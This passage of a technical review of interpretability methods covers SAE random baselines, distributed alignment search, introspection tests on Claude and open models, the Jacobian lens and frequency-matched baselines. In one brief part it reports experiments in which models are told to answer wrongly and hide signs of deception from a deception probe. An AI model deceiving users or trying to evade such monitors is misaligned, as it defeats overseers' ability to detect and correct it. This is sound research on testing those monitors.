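where u is any direction at right angles to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random r is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so training can choose u to point almost exactly at that feature. The latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, while a typical random direction has about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation correctly excludes a cosine near 1, but it doesn't exclude 0.6, which may be enough for an edit to work.

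Under a tighter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, which caps the similarity to a given feature at about 0.31, variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691. Causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. The learned part of the directions therefore can't fully explain the good scores, although the encoder is trained at every setting. The editing test also includes training a selection of which latents to swap, which can raise a poor dictionary's score.

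A baseline can also match the full SAE because the measure barely separates working SAEs from failed ones. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the full SAEs scored only about 0.53 on causal editing. One frozen-decoder baseline failed altogether, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. This near-tie shows that none of the SAEs tested edited the model well, not that random directions work as well as learned ones.

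Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap for each measure separately. A fully random SAE would also be useful, because it would show how much of each score comes from the parts that the baselines still train.

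### Distributed alignment search

Swapping parts of a network's activations and observing the output might seem safe from these problems, since it tests what the network uses. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, does this in a systematic way. The researcher begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. For example, a network that receives four items and answers whether "the first two match" agrees with "the last two match" might compute each of those facts separately. Given the items A, A, B, B, both facts are true, so the answer is yes. If we replace the first fact with its value for C, D, E, E, where it is false, the algorithm's answer becomes no. DAS looks for a part of the activation that behaves like that fact. It uses an invertible map φ to re-express activations in new coordinates, takes the first k coordinates from one input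 and the rest from the other, and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(first k of φ(h_source), remaining coordinates of φ(h_base))

The network then continues from h′. Gradient descent adjusts φ, but not the network, to make its outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs on which they agree.

In the original method φ was linear, essentially a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable φ exists for *any* network that solves the task and practically any algorithm for solving it. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activation at a layer and that every possible output has some activation that leads to it. An unrestricted φ could then identify both original inputs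 from the mixed coordinates, work out the algorithm's answer and convert it to an activation that makes the network give that answer. φ would perform all the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used small reversible neural networks for φ and ran the method on models with random weights, which don't solve the task and so fall outside the theorem. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on the matching task. They also tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The alignment was nearly perfect in random models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their alignment scores were lower after training than before. A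 measure that scores the negative control higher than the trained model can't be detecting what the model learned in training.

Linear maps were much better at distinguishing trained from untrained models. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, their accuracy roughly followed its performance, which began to improve around step 3,000. An eight-layer φ scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including before training.

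A blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, reports a more thorough check of the linear method on BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when negation may reverse the answer, and the hypothesised algorithm tracks negation and word meaning separately. The best of three runs on the trained model scored 0.952, while fully random weights gave scores between 0.360 and 0.393. The post also used cascading randomisation, which resets layers cumulatively from the output down. Resetting the final classifier barely changed the score (0.947), but resetting the top encoder layer as well lowered it to 0.682, and it fell to 0.551 once the layer under study was also random. With the trained model and shuffled target answers, the score was 0.507.

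The random network's scores are probably at chance, although the post describes them as well below it. The post reports that the random network had an F1 of 0.333 on the task, which is what a model gets on two equally common classes if it always gives the same answer and the F1 is averaged over the classes. The alignment score seems to use the same scale. If so, the random BERT gave nearly constant answers, which left little variation in the output for a linear map to control. Random weights are then an easier control to pass here than the gap in scores suggests. The shuffled answers are more informative because they use a network that responds to the swaps. The post also notes that Geiger and colleagues had some success using a linear map on random networks, where scores rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. A wider hidden layer can thus restore some of the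 capacity that φ loses by being linear.

Testing φ on new inputs is a further safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, so the flexible map had probably memorised facts about particular names. Restricting φ to linear maps also prevents most of the problem, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant facts linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store some facts nonlinearly. Allowing for that possibility requires a more flexible map, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible to let it be.

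## Comparing a measure across trained models

Comparing two trained models can be a more specific test than comparing a trained model with an untrained one, because the two trained models may differ in little except the property under study. An untrained network lacks everything that training produces, so a measure that distinguishes it from a trained one could be responding to any effect of training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to lie and another to answer the same questions honestly. A deception probe should score higher on the lying copy. If it gives both copies the same score, it is detecting something they share.

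Researchers should make a prediction before they check whether a measure stays flat across model sizes, because either result can look like a success afterwards. They can interpret a rise as evidence that the property emerges with scale, or a flat result as evidence that it is universal.

| Prediction | Result | What follows | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property differs between the models | The readings differ as predicted | The claim survives | Whether the models also differ in something else that affects the measure |
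| The property differs between the models | The readings are equal | The measure does not track the property | Whether the comparison was precise enough to reveal a difference |
| The property is general | The measure fires on a second model | The claim extends to that model | Whether the measure stays silent on a negative control model |
| The property is general | The measure stays silent on a second model | The property is not general, or the instrument failed | Whether the measure fires on a positive control model |

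If the measure fails to detect the property in a model known to have it, the measure is faulty, and its negative results on other models are not evidence about whether they have the property.

### When two readings count as equal

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two readings are equal, so a claim that a measure is flat across models needs an *equivalence test*. The analyst chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. Analysts usually compute the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each direction.

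Suppose the deception probe's AUROC is 0.02 higher on the lying copy, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.07. With a margin of 0.10, the two readings are equivalent, because the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. With a margin of 0.05, the result is undecided, because the interval extends past 0.05, which rules out claiming equivalence, but also includes zero, which rules out claiming a difference. If the estimated difference stayed at 0.02, the analyst would need about 2.8 times as many independent examples to establish equivalence at 0.05.

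The margin should come from the claim, because an analyst who chooses it after seeing the interval can always pick one that gives the preferred answer. If the claim predicts a gap of at least 0.10, these data refute it.

### What to match first

A measure can differ between models for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to capture. For example, tokenizers differ, so a word may be one token in one model and three in another. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, counted appearances of the concept "Italy" in the activations of Qwen3.6-27B and found the English token 344 times and the Chinese one 102 times. Counting only English words would underestimate how often the concept appears in Qwen relative to a model that rarely uses Chinese.

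Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but in the first third of a 64-layer one, so analysts usually compare layers at the same fraction of total depth. They should also search the same number of layers in each model, so that the deeper one doesn't gain an advantage from having more layers to search.

The typical length, or norm, of activations also varies across models. Adding a vector of length 10 is a large change if activations typically have length 20, but a negligible one if they typically have length 2,000. Scaling the added vector to the typical activation length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for persona vectors, removes most of this difference. Cosine similarity ignores overall length, but a few dimensions with very large values can still dominate it.

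The prompt format can matter as much as any of these. Chat models use different templates, and some write out their reasoning unless the researcher turns this off. A model that declines to discuss its inner states will score zero on an introspection test regardless of what it can detect.

### Two tests of introspection in Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own activations. The main method, *concept injection*, is to add a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and ask the model about it. To build a vector for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. In the test, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected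 one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent. The model often reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

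Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally, by an internal route, on the state it describes. The report must also rest on a representation *of* that state, not just put the state into words. Pushing a model towards the word "love" could make it complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without any such representation. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

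The "think / don't think" test measures control rather than detection. The model copies a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely the activations during copying aligned with a vector for that word. Alignment was higher under "think" than under "don't think", but was somewhat above baseline even under "don't think".

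Detection was best in the two most capable Claude models. Later training also affected it, since some older models tended to decline the task and variants trained not to refuse did better. The "think / don't think" effect appeared in every model, regardless of capability.

### The effect that generalised

An independent replication, published as a forum post with its code, ran the "think / don't think" experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Its baseline was the range of similarities to vectors for unrelated words, which is stricter than zero similarity. Every model exceeded this baseline under "think" and stayed near it under "don't think". Prompts that merely mentioned the word, such as "I often think about" followed by the word, produced a much smaller gap between their positive and negative versions.

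The replication compared models of different sizes by searching 19 relative depths in each model and dividing each word's gap by its variation across sentences. For Gemma 3, whose activations have a few dimensions with outsized values, it first subtracted an average activation. It found no clear trend with size in either the Qwen3 or the Gemma 3 models. However, it ran no equivalence test, and with so few models per family, it could have missed a moderate trend.

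The result makes Lindsey's observation more general, but it also makes sophisticated self-monitoring an unlikely cause, since a model with 270 million parameters shows the effect. Lindsey had suggested a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks the upcoming text as worth attending to and certain attention heads respond. The replication is consistent with that mechanism but did not examine the heads.

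This control also does not extend to every internal signal. In a further test in the replication, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were told to give wrong answers on purpose and to suppress any sign of deception in their activations. Both kept giving wrong answers, but any drop in the deception probe's performance from its usual level was within noise.

### Injection on a 405-billion-parameter model

Another forum replication tried concept injection on Llama 3.1 405B with two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. It ran 20 trials for each combination. None of the 400 trials met all of Lindsey's criteria, and none of the 80 control trials produced a false positive. At low strengths the model wrote coherently but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in text that was otherwise nonsense. Injecting at other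 layers did not improve the results.

If Llama had a success rate of 20 per cent at one of these settings, the chance that all 20 trials there would fail is about 1 per cent. With a success rate of 10 per cent, that chance is about 12 per cent. Testing only two concepts is a greater weakness, because the 400 trials give little evidence about any others. The replication also used weights stored at reduced precision, which might have disturbed the model's response to the injected vectors.

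The study also lacked a positive control model. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same code on Claude's activations, so an error in the code would produce the same result as a model that can't introspect. A Qwen 2.5 32B model that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to notice such interventions could partly fill this role. It detected 95.5 per cent of them with no false positives (cited in Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*). If the Llama code also found nothing in that model, its null result on Llama would be little evidence that Llama can't introspect.

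The result counts against the claim that any large, fine-tuned language model can do what Opus did. The replicator tentatively suggests that Anthropic's later training produces the ability, but Llama and Claude differ in too many ways for one failed replication to identify the cause.

### Anomaly detection and entropy

A model may also detect a disturbance without identifying it as internal. Lindsey's trials can't distinguish this from introspection, because in both cases the model should answer yes after an injection and no otherwise. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they manipulated the prompt and left the activations alone. A model that only detects anomalies should flag both kinds of tampering, while one that inspects its internal states should single out the injections. The three open models they tested could not reliably tell injections from prompt manipulations.

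They also argue that passing this test would not be enough to show introspection. All of a model's answers depend on its activations, but nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a film review is favourable. By their definition, introspection requires a second process that is about the process producing the answer, and finding one requires evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers.

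Another forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes the even simpler explanation that injection makes the model less certain of any answer. A model that would normally give a confident "no" would then become more likely to say "yes", and the still-active injected vector would make it name the concept. The post tested 14 open models from five families, injecting 50 concepts at seven relative depths. It measured how far injection shifted each model towards "yes" on the detection question, then subtracted the shift on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?".

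Lindsey had also asked unrelated questions and reported no increase in "yes" answers. But according to the post, answer rates can hide a shift. If injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, a question that starts at −8 moves to −5. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.03 to 0.7 per cent, which a researcher would hardly notice. The same increase moves a question from −1 to 2 and raises the probability from 27 to 88 per cent.

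Across all 14 models, the detection question shifted on average only 0.013 further than the factual questions, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but individual scores ranged from −2.83 for one Qwen model to 4.14 for another. The interval is too narrow to describe models in general. If the average weights the models equally and each model counts as one observation, the four most extreme reported scores are enough to imply an interval of at least one unit either side of the average. The result therefore shows that the measure is unreliable across models and does not establish that the models lack a detection advantage.

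The post's mismatch test is more informative. It injected the vector for one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked the model about a distant one, such as "oceans". A model that could identify the injected concept should say "yes" more readily when the question matches it. No model showed a significant difference, but the post did not set a margin for treating the two conditions as equivalent.

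These studies weaken the case that a model is introspecting when it answers "yes", even when it also names the right concept. They also weaken the claim that scale alone produces the ability. None of them tested Claude, so they don't overturn the 20 per cent success rate. Claude's zero false positives and early reports are harder to explain by uncertainty alone. Researchers at Anthropic could settle much of this by running the mismatched questions and the altered prompts on the original models.

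### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They made a claim about what the lens reveals within one model, and other researchers have since tested that claim on very different architectures. Murphy and Brostow used the lens to compare the geometry of different models.

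The computation starts with a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the final layer would change in response, at that position and every later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own output step, where W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score:

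lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a change in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every prompt, but raises the score of "eight" by 0.9 in half of them and lowers it by 0.9 in the rest. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens associates the direction only with "spider". An older method, the *logit lens*, skips J_ℓ and applies the output step directly, as if every layer used the final layer's coordinates.

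When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps worked in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Sonnet and Opus could still differ, since the 90 per cent interval for the difference between their rates runs from about −15 to 15 points if each rate comes from 50 independent trials.

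Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have a small "workspace" of concepts that the models can report, hold in mind and reason with. One of their controls against artefacts was a randomly rotated copy of the lens, which keeps the geometry of the lens vectors but breaks their relation to the rest of the model. The attention heads that best relayed the real vectors between positions did so much more strongly and faithfully than the heads that best relayed the rotated ones.

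### From Claude to Qwen and GPT-2

If the workspace is a general feature of language models, the lens should also work outside Claude. A team led by a researcher whom Anthropic had asked for a public review reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, using only 25 prompts to fit the lens. One of the original controls gave a less clear result on Qwen. In Claude, swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from that step. On some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective.

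Wang and Reid repeated the experiments more systematically on the same Qwen model, fitting the lens on 1,000 prompts. In one test, the original study swapped concepts such as France and China across a range of questions, and 76 of 192 answers changed accordingly. In Qwen, 80 of 192 did. Wang and Reid say that the results match. The difference is 2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from about −6 to 10, so the results are equivalent within a margin of 15 points but narrowly miss a margin of 10. The true uncertainty is greater because the 192 trials reuse the same 16 question types.

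The clearest reported failure comes from a beginner's forum post on GPT-2, a model family from 2019. The J-lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The code passed two sensible checks. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network.

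However, the J-lens is not meant to predict the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it rarely matches Claude's next token before the last few layers. The post's second test, on tokens up to five positions further ahead, is closer to their claim, and the J-lens did worse there too. The fit used at most 150 sequences and was sensitive to how it treated the start of each text, where activation vectors can be unusually long. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

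The post gives good reason not to prefer the J-lens for predicting GPT-2's output. It provides less evidence about the workspace because it did not test whether the lens finds unspoken steps in problems that GPT-2 can solve. If GPT-2 can't solve any problems that require such steps, there may be none for the lens to find.

### Silence that came from the lens

Wang and Reid also tested two *looped* models, which reuse the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times. Their first lens for Ouro was faulty. It was fitted to the final layer, as in an ordinary model, and returned mostly punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses fitted to the end of each loop returned meaningful words from the same activations. For a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, they returned "Italy" from the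 second loop onwards.

In Huginn, the number of readable concepts measured with four lenses appeared to grow from one repetition to the next only because later activations were closer to the layer for which their lens had been fitted, and the lens works better at short range. After Wang and Reid fitted a lens to the end of every repetition, the count stayed roughly level through the middle of the model.

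With lenses suited to each model, the tests gave these results:

| Test | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept the model is about to name | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swap a concept across many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Swap the unspoken step in a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Two-step questions answered correctly without a swap | near 100% | 63% | 48% | 28% |
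| Name a concept injected from outside | most trials | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Wang and Reid point out that Huginn's poor result on two-step questions partly reflects lack of ability, because a swap can't redirect reasoning the model doesn't do. But lack of ability can't explain all of it. As a share of the questions each model answered correctly without a swap, successful swaps were 82 per cent in Qwen, 60 per cent in Ouro and 20 per cent in Huginn.

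The last row is relevant to the introspection results because Ouro serves as the positive control that the Llama study lacked. The test worked on Ouro, so a general error in the code can't easily explain its null results on Qwen and Huginn. Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's result to its training, which required readable output at the end of every loop, but the three models also differ in size, architecture and data.

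Wang and Reid asked each of the three models to bring an absent concept to mind, and in all three the lens found it no more often than unrelated concepts. They attribute this to the lens being unable to detect content that isn't influencing the next token. This seems too strong, because J_ℓ is an average computed in advance and doesn't depend on what the model is using for the current prompt. The lens could miss content stored in directions that rarely affect the output. But in another test, they told Qwen to concentrate on an unrelated topic while copying a text, and the lens found the topic in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent without that instruction.

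### A scrambled control

The best-matched pair in the study is Ouro and Ouro-Thinking, a version of Ouro fine-tuned on about 8.3 million reasoning examples. The two share an architecture and a prompt format, so most of the differences listed earlier don't arise. Wang and Reid conclude that the fine-tuning did not reorganise the workspace, and many readings barely changed. Both models named 31 per cent of injected concepts, for instance. But success at swapping a concept the model was about to name fell from 80 to 69 per cent. If each figure is based on about 133 trials, the 90 per cent interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 20 points, so this success rate probably did change.

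One measurement changed much more. Gurnee and colleagues had tested how a model handles an ambiguous word by blending the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, from all one to all the other. In Claude's early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend, but from the start of the supposed workspace it switched abruptly between the countries. Wang and Reid measured the width of this transition as the share of the blending range over which the response goes from 10 to 90 per cent. A linear response has a width of 0.8. Ouro's width was 0.55 and Ouro-Thinking's was 0.20, which suggests that reasoning training made the model switch more sharply between interpretations.

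However, a scrambled control also became sharper, and its width fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Wang and Reid don't describe what they scrambled. The control accounts for less of the effect in absolute terms than in relative terms. In absolute terms, the width fell by 0.35 for the real concepts and by 0.12 for the control, so about a third of the sharpening appears in the control. In relative terms, the transition became 2.75 times as sharp for the real concepts and twice as sharp for the control, so the real concepts' gain was only about 1.4 times the control's.

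The control was also sharper than the real measurement in both models. A narrow transition therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has committed to a concept. Even the remaining factor of 1.4 might reflect a general change in how the network responds to blended inputs. Wang and Reid report the sharpening only as a lead because it comes from a single condition.

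## How to build a frequency-matched baseline, and what it has overturned

A frequency-matched baseline is a comparison set of tokens that occur, or latents that fire, about as often as those in the finding. Comparing models can't replace this baseline, because models trained on similar text were trained on similar word frequencies. A measure that tracks only word frequency can therefore give similar readings on every trained model and lower readings on untrained ones. We would expect the same pattern from a measure of a concept that all language models learn.

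### How frequency enters activations

A few words, such as "the", make up a large share of any text, while most of the vocabulary is rare. Training adjusts a common word's vector far more often than a rare word's, which affects where the vectors end up. *Where New Words Are Born* (2020), which examines the words around new coinages in embedding space, cites evidence that words of similar frequency tend to lie close together. A set of equally common words may therefore look like a cluster even if they are unrelated in meaning.

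Frequency also affects whether a model stores a fact in a simple form. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied 25 factual relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit one linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the activation from which it predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit subjects' activations and counted how often the model named the intended new object, such as "guitar".

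The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text. Counts of the subject or the object alone predicted it less well (0.66 and 0.59). In the two larger models, edits almost always succeeded for relations whose pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 to 2,000 times, regardless of when in training they appeared. In a model with a billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. In OLMo-7B, edits to these pairs worked only 44 per cent of the time, but the model still answered 84 per cent of questions about them correctly, so a missing linear representation is not evidence that the model lacks the fact.

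Merullo and colleagues also estimated how often an object occurred in the training corpus, using only measurements of how well a map worked and how confidently the model answered. For relations left out of the fit, about 70 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates from the model's confidence and accuracy alone were barely better than guessing. A measurement can thus contain a good deal of information about frequency even when frequency is not used to compute it.

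An SAE latent's frequency is how often it fires. An SAE gains more from a latent for a common feature than from one for a rare feature, which fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that most SAEs recovered mainly the common features of artificial data. Latents that fire often can be harder to label, even though they give researchers more examples to work from. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose. Some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and many of these have no evident meaning.

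### Tokens, latents and classes

Researchers use the word "frequency" for at least three different counts, and matching on one of them doesn't control for the others.

| Frequency | What it counts | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a token in the corpus | Occurrences in the training text | Concept words resemble one another because all of them are common | Compare them with equally common words |
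| Of a latent's firing | The share of tokens on which the latent is active | A latent that is active almost everywhere will overlap with any concept | Compare it with latents that fire equally often |
| Of a class among the labels | The share of examples with each label | Always guessing the largest class gives high accuracy | Balance the classes, or keep their sizes fixed when shuffling |

The same word can be much more frequent in one dataset than in another. "Mitochondria" is rare in ordinary text but may occur in half the questions of a biology test, so a latent for it would fire often on the test and rarely elsewhere.

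An *enrichment* score corrects for the frequency of a class. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) computes it by dividing how often a token comes next when a latent is active by how often it comes next overall. Suppose "the" makes up 6 per cent of next tokens when a latent is active and 5 per cent overall, while "Paris" makes up 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. A raw count would label the latent "the", even though "Paris" has an enrichment of 100 and "the" only 1.2.

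### The matching procedure

1. Choose the frequency that could produce the reading, and the corpus in which to count it.
2. Take logarithms of the counts.
3. Match each item in the finding with others of similar log frequency, either by dividing the range into bins or by finding each item's nearest neighbour.
4. Check how much imbalance remains.
5. Draw many matched sets, compute the test statistic on each and compare the real value with the results.

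The best corpus is the model's own training text. The Pythia models are popular here because their training corpus, the Pile, is public. For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues counted words in the exact sequences used in training, which took about a day on 900 processors. Searching whole documents instead gave almost the same counts for pairs of words, but they were slightly too high because training splits long documents. If a developer keeps the training text secret, the counts have to come from a similar public corpus.

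Logarithms are appropriate because ratios between word frequencies matter more than differences. Ten extra occurrences per million words barely change the frequency of a word that occurs 500 times per million, but they make a word that occurs once per million eleven times as frequent. If bins have equal width on the log scale, the ratio between the upper and lower frequency limits is the same for every bin. If 12 of the 40 words in a finding fall in one bin, each matched set contains 12 other words from that bin.

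Nearest-neighbour matching usually has a *caliper*, the largest difference allowed within a pair. A narrower caliper gives better matches but leaves more items unmatched. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports this trade-off for the group of latents whose accuracy was still lower after matching. Its calipers are differences in percentile rank of firing frequency. The imbalance left after matching is measured by the *standardised mean difference*, the gap between the two groups' average frequencies divided by their standard deviation.

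| Matching | Latents that found a partner | Imbalance in frequency | Difference in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| Within 20 percentiles | 86% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| Within 10 percentiles | 70% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| Within 5 percentiles | 55% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

A common rule of thumb is that imbalance should be below 0.1, which rules out the widest of these calipers. The difference in accuracy is about the same under all three, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which caliper is used. But the narrowest caliper discards 45 per cent of the latents in the group, and a matched comparison describes only the latents that have a match.

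Words matched on frequency alone can still differ in other ways. Rare words tend to be longer than common ones and are more often names. *Where New Words Are Born* therefore pairs each new word with an older one of similar frequency and the same length. In its stricter control set, the older word's frequency must also have been stable for 18 decades.

Matched latents can also support a causal claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* took 405 latents with high enrichment scores, paired each with a similarly active latent, and tested both on the same token. Deleting a latent counted as support if it worsened predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions. This happened for 45 per cent of the enriched latents and 0.5 per cent of their partners, so a latent's level of activity can't explain its specific effect. Even so, the deletion test did not support the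 labels of more than half of the enriched latents.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has a distinct representation of kinship. The activations for 40 kinship words, such as "mother" and "brother", have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.40 for 40 words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Word frequency could explain the gap of 0.22, because most of the kinship words are common and most of the random words are rare.

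The researcher then draws sets of 40 unrelated words with the same frequencies, and their average similarity is 0.58. The gap splits into two parts:

0.62 − 0.40 = (0.58 − 0.40) + (0.62 − 0.58) = 0.18 + 0.04

So 0.18 of the 0.22, or about 82 per cent, is associated with frequency. We can't conclude that frequency causes this part, because common words also tend to be shorter and have more meanings. From these data, we can attribute at most the remaining 0.04 to kinship.

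The spread of scores across the matched sets determines whether the 0.04 gap is meaningful. If 119 of the 999 sets score at least 0.62, the usual formula gives p = (119 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.12, and the evidence for a kinship effect is weak. If only four do, p = 0.005, and a small effect remains after matching. The researcher should then check whether the matched words are still slightly rarer than the kinship words, because that difference could account for a gap of this size.

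### When matching removes the effect

Frequency matching is a mistake when the concept under study causes the frequency. Suppose the claim is that a model represents how famous people are. Fame makes names appear more often in text, so matching famous and obscure people on name frequency removes most of the difference under study. The remaining pairs would be unusual, such as a film star and an obscure clerk with the same name. If the measure then shows no difference between the groups, that result is weak evidence about whether the model represents fame.

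The same problem arises with latents. A latent for a broad concept, such as "text about law", fires more often than one for a narrow concept, such as "the Treaty of Utrecht", because it is broad. Matching broad and narrow latents on firing frequency would select unusually rare broad latents and unusually common narrow ones. Before matching, an analyst should decide whether frequency is a separate cause of the reading or part of how the concept produces it. If it is part of how the concept produces the reading, it is better to report the comparison with and without matching and explain that the two versions measure different things.

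Matching can also move the comparison to a range where no effect could appear. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies latents from a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. An early test matched the most and least stable latents on firing frequency and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latent was interpretable. The paper then focused on latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, because a different measure had shown that the effect was concentrated at lower frequencies. That was reasonable, but a positive result in that range can't be extended to frequent latents.

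### Weighting interpretability scores by firing frequency

An SAE's average interpretability score usually weights every latent equally, however rarely it fires. Smith and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this can mislead. In their hypothetical SAE, most latents each detect one specific pair of adjacent words, while a few dense latents account for nearly all of the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The average score is high because the word-pair latents are easy to describe, even though they explain almost nothing about any given activation.

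They suggest weighting each latent's score sᵢ by its firing frequency fᵢ:

weighted score = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

For instance, a dictionary might have 9,900 word-pair latents that score 0.9 and each fire on one token in 100,000, plus 100 dense latents that score 0.1 and each fire on half of all tokens. The ordinary average, 0.89, describes a latent drawn at random from the dictionary. The average weighted by firing frequency, 0.10, describes a latent drawn from those active on a typical token.

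A few dense latents can determine the weighted score almost entirely, and the score changes with the text, since a latent for polite requests fires more in chats than in encyclopaedias. The score can also rise without a real gain in interpretability. Smith and colleagues added a training penalty for latents that fire too often, which removed most of the dense ones and tended to raise the weighted score. But they point out that the penalty may have split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. They recommend reporting both averages. Even with both, a claim that one kind of latent is more interpretable than another still needs frequency matching.

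### Words that seemed to change their meaning

Accounting for word frequency overturned a well-known result about word vectors before large language models existed. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) proposed a "law of conformity", which states that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. They recommended the law as a null model for later studies of language change. Their evidence came from comparing each word's vectors across texts from different periods.

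A vector estimated from few occurrences is noisy, and noise looks like change. Suppose that a word's meaning stays the same, and that each period's estimate misses the true vector by an independent error whose squared length averages σ²/n, where n is the number of occurrences. The expected squared distance between the two estimates is then

σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

A word that occurs 50 times per period will therefore seem to have moved 100 times as far, in squared distance, as one that occurs 5,000 times, even though neither has changed.

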